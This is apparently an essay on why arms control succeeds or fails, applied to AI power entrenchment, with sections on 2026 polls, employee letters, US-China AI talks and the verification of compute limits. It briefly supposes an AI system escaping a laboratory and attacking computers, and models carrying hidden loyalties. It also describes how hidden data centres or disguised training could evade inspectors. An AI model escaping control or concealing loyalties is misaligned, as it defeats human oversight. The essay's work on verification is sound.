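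In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals keep arming when they could in principle negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce and save the money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. However, an inspector who can confirm that a base contains no banned weapons also learns how to attack it, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off.

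In this model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it, though the main results also hold if both can arm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lasting peace is worth 100 in total. Without a deal the two states fight, leaving the watcher with 70 and its rival with 10. Secret arming uses almost none of the rival's resources and has a 20% chance of success in each period. Success would raise the rival's prospects from 10 to 50, so cheating gains it 8 on average. The most the watcher can offer the rival for not arming is the 20 that fighting would destroy, and it withdraws this reward if it catches the rival or if the arming succeeds. If the watcher has a chance m of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded, the rival's expected loss from cheating is 20 × (0.2 + 0.8m). That deters cheating if m is at least 25%. If the weapon improved the rival's prospects by twice as much,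 m would have to be at least 75%.

Spies and satellites may be good enough to reach that level. If they aren't, the rival has to admit inspectors, who may learn things that would help the watcher in a war. With a discount factor of 0.99, Coe and Vaynman's formulas imply that no deal can last if inspection raises the watcher's prospects in a war from 70 to more than 82. Above that limit, the watcher's payoff from attacking and the rival's payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming add up to more than the total value of peace. For the more decisive weapon, the limit is 74.

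If inspectors learned only whether the rival was complying, a deal would always be possible in this model, however decisive the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a state could respond to a rival's cheating as well as it could respond to the rival arming without a deal. But the model assumes that a state can make only modest progress in any short period, so it doesn't cover a first move that disables a rival overnight.

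Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded largely to end programmes that no longer existed. The office that hid his weapons also protected him, so inspecting it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. He had good reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. An agreement that barred rulers from putting AI systems in command of their guards would run into the same difficulty. Inspectors would have to examine the guards, and a ruler who feared a coup would want foreigners to know as little as possible about them.

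Better tools can ease the trade-off. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. Satellites could lose track of mobile missiles, so in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors could have entered American weapons factories. The 1987 treaty limited where inspectors could go. It also relied on a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

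The three arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Governments cited the dangers of inspection in private as well as in public, but those dangers also give officials who dislike a deal a respectable reason to refuse it. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) instead blames incompatible aims. If he is right that the United States wants stability while its opponents want to overturn the existing order, better sensors would not help much.

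### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Its delegate at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the raw materials. His speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), said America would wait until the system of control was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its knowledge. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons, then destroy all existing ones within three months, and set up a system of control afterwards.

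Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while America still had its bombs, and would have had to trust America to give them up. Baruch proposed to proceed in stages, but America would still have given up its bombs late in the process. Under Gromyko's plan, America would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could reliably detect a Soviet one.

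The American experts who drafted the original scheme distrusted inspection. Peaceful and military atomic work used much the same materials and plants, so inspectors would have had to judge what a government intended to do with them. International ownership avoided this problem, because if only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else seen running one was breaking the rules. Baruch warned, however, that a country which seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. He wanted swift punishment, so he insisted that no great power should be able to veto it, which the Soviet Union refused to accept.

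Probably no order of steps would have worked. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would not have given up his bomb and understood that President Truman would not give up his. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude that such radical schemes can attract broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical".

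American officials also disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need about 20 years. Two senior scientific advisers had guessed three or four, and the first Soviet test came in 1949. A government that overestimates its lead will see less reason to trade it for an agreement while the lead still has value.

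### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

In the 1920s, the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy. According to the U.S. Navy, the limits were below existing levels, and most of the signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships to meet them.

No inspectors checked these limits on warships. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty told ministers that investigation was "clearly unnecessary". Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. Factories, for example, could switch from building airliners to building bombers. As Coe and Vaynman show, Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had discovered this, it might have stopped believing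 Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. The powers therefore limited the ships they could all see and kept competing in other weapons.

Japan had a reason to accept the smallest share of the three. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat. An unequal limit can suit the weaker party if the alternative is a race it would probably lose. But Katō could not bind his successors, and Japanese leaders who wanted parity later turned against the ratio. The UK Parliament's treaty records show that Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. Because Japan left openly and battleships are slow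 to build, the other parties had time to respond.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. According to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025), non-aligned states had called for strict verification, but Cold War tensions prevented it. Cross (2021) explains that American officials doubted the Soviet Union would accept inspectors on its territory. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may hold a veto.

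President Nixon had ended America's offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet leaders decided to do the opposite at about the same time. They used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more dangerous, and hid much of the work inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Estimates of the number of people involved range from 25,000 to 60,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?*. The outside world learned of the programme only between 1989 and 1992, so detection took at least 17 years.

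Fear of American cheating seems to have contributed to the Soviet decision. Zilinskas writes that leading Soviet biologists wanted money for modern genetics, and told the Politburo that the United States was already using it to develop weapons. Soviet military intelligence, which routinely exaggerated American threats, probably supported them. The United States had in fact stopped, but the two sides had not agreed on inspections that could have shown this or exposed the Soviet cheating. The official documents are still secret, so Zilinskas reconstructed these motives largely from the accounts of scientists who never saw the top-level decisions. He also gives other reasons for the programme, including that the Soviet army wanted any advanced technology and that the work could probably be kept hidden.

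Even with inspections, the Soviet biological weapons program might have been missed, because laboratories that make vaccines and laboratories that make weapons can use the same equipment, and there is little for a satellite to photograph. In 1992 Russia promised to let British and American visitors into its military biological institutes, but it didn't keep the promise.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its extension in 1995

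The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, did provide for inspectors, but it required much less of the leading powers. The five states that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, but promised not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of their civilian nuclear plants.

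Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few in number and often separate from other military secrets, so inspecting them is less dangerous to the host than inspecting army bases. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, still hid the extent of its nuclear programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War. Even so, only a handful more countries have built nuclear weapons since the treaty took effect in 1970.

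The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also protected the position of the states that already had nuclear weapons. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that American and Soviet leaders used Cold War arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The non-nuclear members did have one source of leverage, because a majority of members would decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or only for fixed periods.

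By the time members made that decision in May 1995, 111 of the 178 parties had sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension, and 14 had sponsored a rival proposal for renewable 25-year periods. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that the president of the conference observed that a majority clearly existed, asked whether anyone objected, and declared the treaty extended without a vote. Malaysia's delegate then said there was no consensus. He would have preferred a secret ballot, which he believed would have produced a different result, and he warned that others might interpret the decision as "legalizing nuclear-weapon States for eternity". China's delegate replied that the extension in no way perpetuated the five states' privilege.

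Nobody can check Malaysia's guess about how a secret ballot would have gone. But states falsify their preferences as officials do, so a public list of sponsors is a poor measure of what governments privately wanted, particularly when powerful allies were asking them to sign.

Periodic renewal would have given the non-nuclear members a regular chance to demand progress on disarmament. Malaysia's delegate said the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads in 1995, up from 38,700 in 1970. But the members made permanent a treaty they had agreed to reconsider, and kept its original inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states. They also adopted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament objectives, which Indonesia and South Africa had proposed linking to the extension, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. Neither the process nor the objectives could compel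 a nuclear state to disarm. The two largest arsenals shrank a great deal after the Cold War, but the treaty's five nuclear states all still have nuclear weapons.

### The Antarctic Treaty, 1959

Seven countries had claims in Antarctica in the 1950s, and some of the claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of them but reserved the right to make their own. The Antarctic Treaty, which these nine countries and three others signed in 1959, left the dispute unsettled. Article IV, printed in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), preserves each country's existing legal position. It forbids new or larger claims and provides that nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim.

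Of the five agreements, the Antarctic Treaty comes closest to keeping future options open. It removed the reward for moving first without making any country concede its position on territorial claims. Suppose that a base costs a country 1 to build and would strengthen its claim by 3. Without the treaty, the country gains 2 by building, whatever its rivals do. Under Article IV, the base adds nothing to the claim, so a country that builds it for that purpose loses 1. Each country can then hold back even if it does not trust the others.

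The treaty also lets the original signatories send observers anywhere in Antarctica at any time and fly over any part of it. They could accept such openness because they kept few secrets there. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, there was almost no trade-off between transparency and security.

Antarctica was an easy case in other ways too. It had no permanent population and no known resource worth the cost of extraction, and a base there offered little military advantage. A country would therefore have gained little by cheating. Waiting also did not weaken any of the claimants, so none of them had to act quickly.

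Article IV also relies on territorial claims being worth much more when other countries recognise them. The signatories could remove most of the value of a new claim by agreeing to ignore it. But an army of AI systems would work whether or not anyone recognised it. A similar rule might help with advantages that depend on recognition, such as legal title to resources in space, but only while no claimant was strong enough to take the resources by force.

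Even this treaty gave a lasting privilege to the countries that arrived first. The twelve original signatories have permanent seats at the meetings that govern Antarctica. Countries that joined later can take part in decisions only while they carry out substantial research there. The treaty had 56 parties by 2023 (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023).

### What separated success from failure

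| Agreement | What the leaders had to give up | Could others see cheating? | Did it fix an unequal order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | A monopoly on the bomb | Probably, through international ownership | Until America gave up its bombs |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Existing ships and the chance to build more | Yes, without inspectors | Yes, until Japan left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Little for America, which had already stopped | No | No |
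| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Very little | Partly | Yes, with no end date |
| Antarctic Treaty | Very little | Yes | Slightly |

The Baruch Plan is the only one of the five that would have required a power to surrender a decisive advantage, and it never took effect. Making violations easy to detect would not have been enough, since the two sides disagreed about who should take the first risk. Ease of detection seems to have mattered more where the leaders had less to lose. States kept to the limits on battleships for years, even though battleships were valuable weapons, because nobody could build one unnoticed. Violations of the ban on biological weapons were easier to hide, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on an enormous scale.

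Those leading in AI may insist on unequal terms before they agree to limits. If those terms never expire, the agreement could itself entrench their lead. Renewal dates would give weaker parties some leverage but would also give a dissatisfied power a chance to leave, so any agreement on AI would need exit terms that address both entrenchment and withdrawal. Signing an agreement is also weak evidence that a government wants restraint. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that policymakers have often pursued disarmament, stability and their own advantage in the same negotiation.

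Five agreements are too few to establish general rules or to separate the effect of visibility from the effect of low stakes, since three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers. These agreements are also famous partly because of how they turned out, and the sample omits proposals that diplomats quietly dropped and weapons that nobody tried to limit. The record of compliance is only as reliable as the means of detecting violations. In 1985, before the extent of the secret Soviet program was widely known, a historian might well have counted the biological weapons ban as a success.

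In each case, states that discovered cheating or lost a partner could still respond. When Japan left the naval treaty, the United States had the shipyards and the time to build a larger fleet. The Soviet biological programme ran for 17 years without giving Moscow any power to stop other countries from arming themselves. If checks on AI development took as long to reveal that a government was entrenching itself, its rivals might no longer be able to respond.

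## What publics, AI company staff and governments say they want

Preventing lock-in is a collective action problem only if most of the people who could prevent it want to. In 2026 Americans answered repeated polls about AI, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, and the presidents of the United States and China held talks. Most of what these people said was about how fast AI is developing or whether humans can control it, and someone can worry about either and still be content for their own side to rule permanently.

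### Polls about speed and control

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 US adults. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The margin of error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points.

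Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 63%, for February. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 65% in the later AP-NORC poll. Either concern fell slightly over the year, or some undecided people chose "about right" in the AP-NORC poll.

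Opinion may also depend on what party leaders say. In a poll from late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported figures of 76% and 54% in late September. Between the two polls, several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown and President Trump opposed one. Republicans may have followed him, but two pollsters asking different questions could also get such a gap by chance.

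In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. A Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose between caution and competition. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

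These answers show that many Americans would like everyone to be more careful. They don't show whether the same people would want the United States to race ahead if China were certain to hold back, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt.

The support for human control doesn't show that people oppose lock-in, because a dictator whose robot soldiers always obeyed him would also have AI under human control. Most respondents were probably thinking of machines that nobody controls, so it is unclear how they would feel about machines that one person controls completely. Labow's figures suggest they would be uneasy, since only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

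To measure opposition to lock-in, pollsters would have to ask different questions, such as whether people would accept permanent American dominance if it ruled out permanent Chinese dominance, or whether a president they admire should be able to command an army that cannot refuse orders. People might oppose lock-in by a wide margin in the abstract but by a much narrower one if their own side stood to benefit. All four polls also sampled only Americans. Chinese opinion would be harder to measure, because many people in China seem to overstate their support for the Communist Party when asked directly.

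### The staff who want a brake

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,100 people had signed when it appeared, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

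The signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" statement want tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They have not said that anyone should use these tools yet. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), stresses that it would not change the present pace. Someone who wanted to race for another five years, or a politician who wants America to win, could therefore sign in good conscience. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the statement a week later and added that America must lead in AI innovation, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026).

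Many of the signatories build the systems they want to be able to slow down. They say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but it could just as well be a stag hunt. The statement fits both, because someone who asks for ways to check on rivals may be willing to stop once the checks are good enough (a stag hunt) or may want them in order to punish cheats (a prisoner's dilemma).

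It also fits less flattering explanations. An engineer may keep building because the work is fascinating and well paid, while sincerely wishing that somebody would regulate it. Others may think their own company is the most responsible and should stay ahead of its competitors. Nobody can tell from a signature which explanation is true.

The number of signatures also does not show how many employees agree. People sometimes publicly support a cause they privately doubt, which is called preference falsification. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, so an employee there took little risk by signing too, and an ambitious one might have thought it would help their career. A signature would be better evidence of conviction at a company whose leaders were hostile to the cause. The list did let employees of rival companies see that they shared a worry. Before July, an engineer at one company could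 only guess how many people at another would welcome a slowdown.

The signatories' shared worry was that automated AI research would advance too fast to oversee. They did not ask for limits on what a government or a company could do with AI that worked as intended.

### The company leaders, and whom pacing would protect

In a letter dated 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told AI companies to agree among themselves on a joint pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). The following weekend, the leaders of several companies called for frontier AI development to slow down.

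Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that this was far from an agreement. The companies had not settled what they would pace, which could be the abilities of their models, the computing power they use, or the share of their resources that goes into developing new systems. Amodei had suggested that independent evaluators work inside each company, with access to its models, records and internal messages, but the rest of the industry had barely responded in substance. Some developers did not support pacing at all, and Leicht thinks a single large defector would leave the world facing almost as much risk as before. The president might also be able to use competition law against companies that coordinated.

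A chief executive who calls for rules that bind everyone gives up nothing until the rules exist, and may gain from them afterwards. Pacing could protect the companies already in front, depending on the kind of limit. Suppose one company's capability is 10 and another's is 8, and the second can advance by 2 a year. If the agreement sets a ceiling that starts at 10 and rises by 1 a year, the second company catches up in two years. If the agreement instead forbids anyone to advance by more than 1 a year, the gap of 2 never closes. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing uses a ceiling, so it leaves out this problem.

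Compliance costs also matter, because a company with billions in revenue can host a team of evaluators more easily than a new company can. If pacing kept the same few companies in front indefinitely, it would be a form of entrenchment, even if its supporters sincerely feared an accident. Their self-interest is a reason to examine the terms closely and to prefer ceilings that other companies can reach, but it does not make their warnings false. The employees' warnings are open to the same suspicion, since many employees own shares.

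Chinese officials had a broader version of the same suspicion. Leicht and Singer report that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to Beijing's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy, and thinks the position could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Anthropic had argued earlier in the year for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which made it hard for a rival to be sure whether the company wanted both countries to slow down or only China.

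### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026. Their governments' AI talks began within a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement during trade talks in September. At the Washington summit later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but judges that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

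Xi and Trump wanted different things from their talks. Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese summary described in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

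The channel had no published rules. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantan, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the next session to take up these questions. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* [What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?] (2026) lists a common scale for grading risks, deadlines for reporting an incident, and consequences for a side that fails to report one. People involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantan that there had been too little time for such details in September.

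Such a channel could be valuable in an accident. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began attacking American computers, a prompt call might stop the US government from mistaking the attack for an act of war. The channel would do little against entrenchment, because no government is going to tell its rival that it has begun replacing its generals with AI systems.

The White House had said the dialogue would meet again by November, but it is unclear whether it did. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. The presidents met there on 19 November. Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the session as scheduled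 for November. Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but notes that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

According to Bessent, the presidents did agree at the summit that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, Udinmwen reported that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

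Taken literally, the commitment does very little to prevent lock-in, because it requires only one human to be involved. An army of machines that attacked only when the president pressed a button would comply, even though no officer would be left who could refuse him. A commitment meant to prevent lock-in would have to specify how many people must approve an order and who may dismiss them. The American and Chinese presidents would have less reason to like such a commitment, because it would limit them at home as well as abroad.

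### How much a cheap promise can change

Actions that same week suggested the opposite. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories must keep their lead. Euronews summed up the two leaders' public positions in the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet a government that wanted mutual restraint but distrusted its rival would also guard its lead. And the side with worse chips would be expected to appeal for cooperation, as Xi did, whether or not it would show restraint if it were ahead.

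A friendly statement should do little to change a careful rival's mind, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival prefers an open future and a 60% chance that it wants to dominate. A rival that prefers an open future would endorse human control of AI 95% of the time. One that wants to dominate would do so 80% of the time, because the endorsement commits it to little and might put others off their guard. An endorsement would then raise the estimated chance that the rival prefers an open future from 40% to only about 44%, which is still too low to justify restraint in the stag hunt with the payoffs used earlier. A refusal would matter more, lowering the estimate from 40% to about 14%.

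If the rival instead let inspectors into its data centres, the probability that it isn't seeking domination would rise from 40% to about 89%, assuming that such a rival might allow inspection 60% of the time and one seeking domination only 5%. The increase is this large because a power seeking domination would have much to lose by doing the same.

Governments that publicly refuse restraint may also be willing to accept it. Trump may reject global regulation to please voters or to get better terms, and Beijing may call a proposal fearmongering because an American company made it. If governments that would accept restraint often talk like this, a refusal is weaker evidence of what they want than the calculation implies. Rivals may still take such statements at face value, in which case the statements will have led both sides into a race that neither wanted.

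Statements that are easy to make can have more effect inside a country than between countries. An officer ordered to remove human commanders from a missile force can now point to something his president reportedly agreed to, and his colleagues will know about it too. That gives them a shared reason to object at the same time, as a constitutional limit does. But "involved" and "major" are vague enough for a president to claim that he is keeping his word, and the officers would have to agree that he wasn't before they could object together.

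## Whether restraint could be verified

A government gives its rivals much better evidence of restraint by letting inspectors into its data centres than by signing a friendly statement. How much the inspectors can verify depends on what the government promised. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Most research on verification deals with promises to limit how powerful AI becomes. A promise not to entrench also concerns whom the AI obeys, how its owners use it in private and what they intend to do later.

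### What would have to be checked

The table ranks seven promises, starting with the easiest for a rival to check. The order is a rough judgement.

| Promise | What a rival would need to observe | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| No new giant data centres | Buildings, cooling plant and power lines | High, even from space |
| No more than an agreed number of AI chips | Factory output and sales | Fairly high, because few companies make them |
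| No training above a set size | What the chips in each data centre are doing | Low from outside, better with equipment on site |
| No secret use of powerful models inside a company or ministry | Internal records and users | Low |
| Human command of the police and army | Orders, staffing and control software | Low for foreigners, higher for insiders |
| No hidden loyalty in AI systems | How a model would behave in situations that have not yet arisen | Very low, even with full access |
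| No wish to rule permanently | Intentions | None |

Promises about buildings, chips and training limit what AI a country can have, and breaking them leaves physical traces. Promises about command and loyalty, which limit who controls the AI, are harder to check because a chip draws about the same power whether a parliament or one man controls the model running on it. A country could therefore prove that it had kept every limit on its AI's abilities without showing how it used the AI it already had.

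### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows what strict limits on AI capability would involve. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and mainly fear that humans will lose control of AI.

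Under the draft, countries would ban any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the limit would be well below what companies had already reached by 2025.

To enforce these limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and put both in monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside those centres. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number is so small because larger groups of chips would reach the banned amount of computation much sooner. If an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its rated speed for this kind of work, 16 of them would take about four years to reach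 that amount. A hundred would take less than eight months, a thousand about three weeks, and ten thousand little more than two days.

The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or that undermines verification. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could track them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

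But people could keep using existing AI models, so a government could obey the whole agreement and still put those models in charge of its police. Scher and colleagues list the concentration of power among the problems that countries could work on during the halt, and they are right that a halt would give countries time to do so.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

New chips are the easiest part to count. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could record each chip and track it to a registered data centre. If governments couldn't agree on the count, they could stop production altogether.

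Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those may belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips would be enough for a hundred secret sites with 10,000 chips each.

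An agreement would probably start with each country declaring its own data centres. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight, so other countries would want to look for undeclared sites. Satellites can help, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as a complementary layer of verification.

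Satellite images work well only for finding large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a satellite image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more of them to check. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres exceed 10 megawatts, while an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts.

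Satellites become unreliable for detecting sites of about 10,000 chips or fewer, while a site with about 1,000 chips could break the draft agreement's training ban in three weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. If governments tracked every new chip, the problem would stop growing, because hidden sites could use only the chips they already had.

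### Confirming what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where a data centre is can make sure that it is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a reliable last resort, because cutting the power at a single point shuts down every chip in a building. It is much harder to confirm that running chips are doing only permitted work, such as answering users' questions with an existing model.

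One way to verify restraint is to measure the electricity a chip draws. Training and answering questions draw current in different patterns, which a sensor outside the chip can record. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on a single Nvidia H200, using a program that learned the patterns of permitted work and flagged anything that didn't match. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including deliberately disguised training. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

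One false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if 10,000 chips each produced them that often, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. They might manage this by investigating only alarms that came from many chips together, since large training runs use many chips. Kimpson's model was also thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, and the method may not work as well in a full data centre.

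Another way is to record the data that goes in and out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that does this while keeping the contents secret. The device turns each message into a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the messages. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching messages to a sealed facility, where computers check whether they fit the declared work. An altered message would produce a different hash. The operator can monitor the line that carries the hashes to make sure no other information leaks to the inspectors.

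A small number of random checks can work well. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand. By the same formula, the chance falls to about 27% if one record in ten thousand is false. The device would make it harder to get the results of forbidden work out of the building, but only if inspectors were sure that every connection to the outside passed through it. It would not stop the work itself.

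The chips themselves could also provide evidence. Some already have a feature called confidential computing, which seals off a calculation even from the chip's owner and can prove to an outsider which program ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says this feature needs more research before anyone could rely on it for a treaty. The paper also reports that it did not yet work across many chips at once, as large training runs would require, but this finding came from an earlier source and newer chips may have improved.

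### What employees and spies could add

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes, and staff interviews. These three need no new technology, so governments could start using them first. They could also reveal hidden sites, which equipment inside a declared data centre cannot do.

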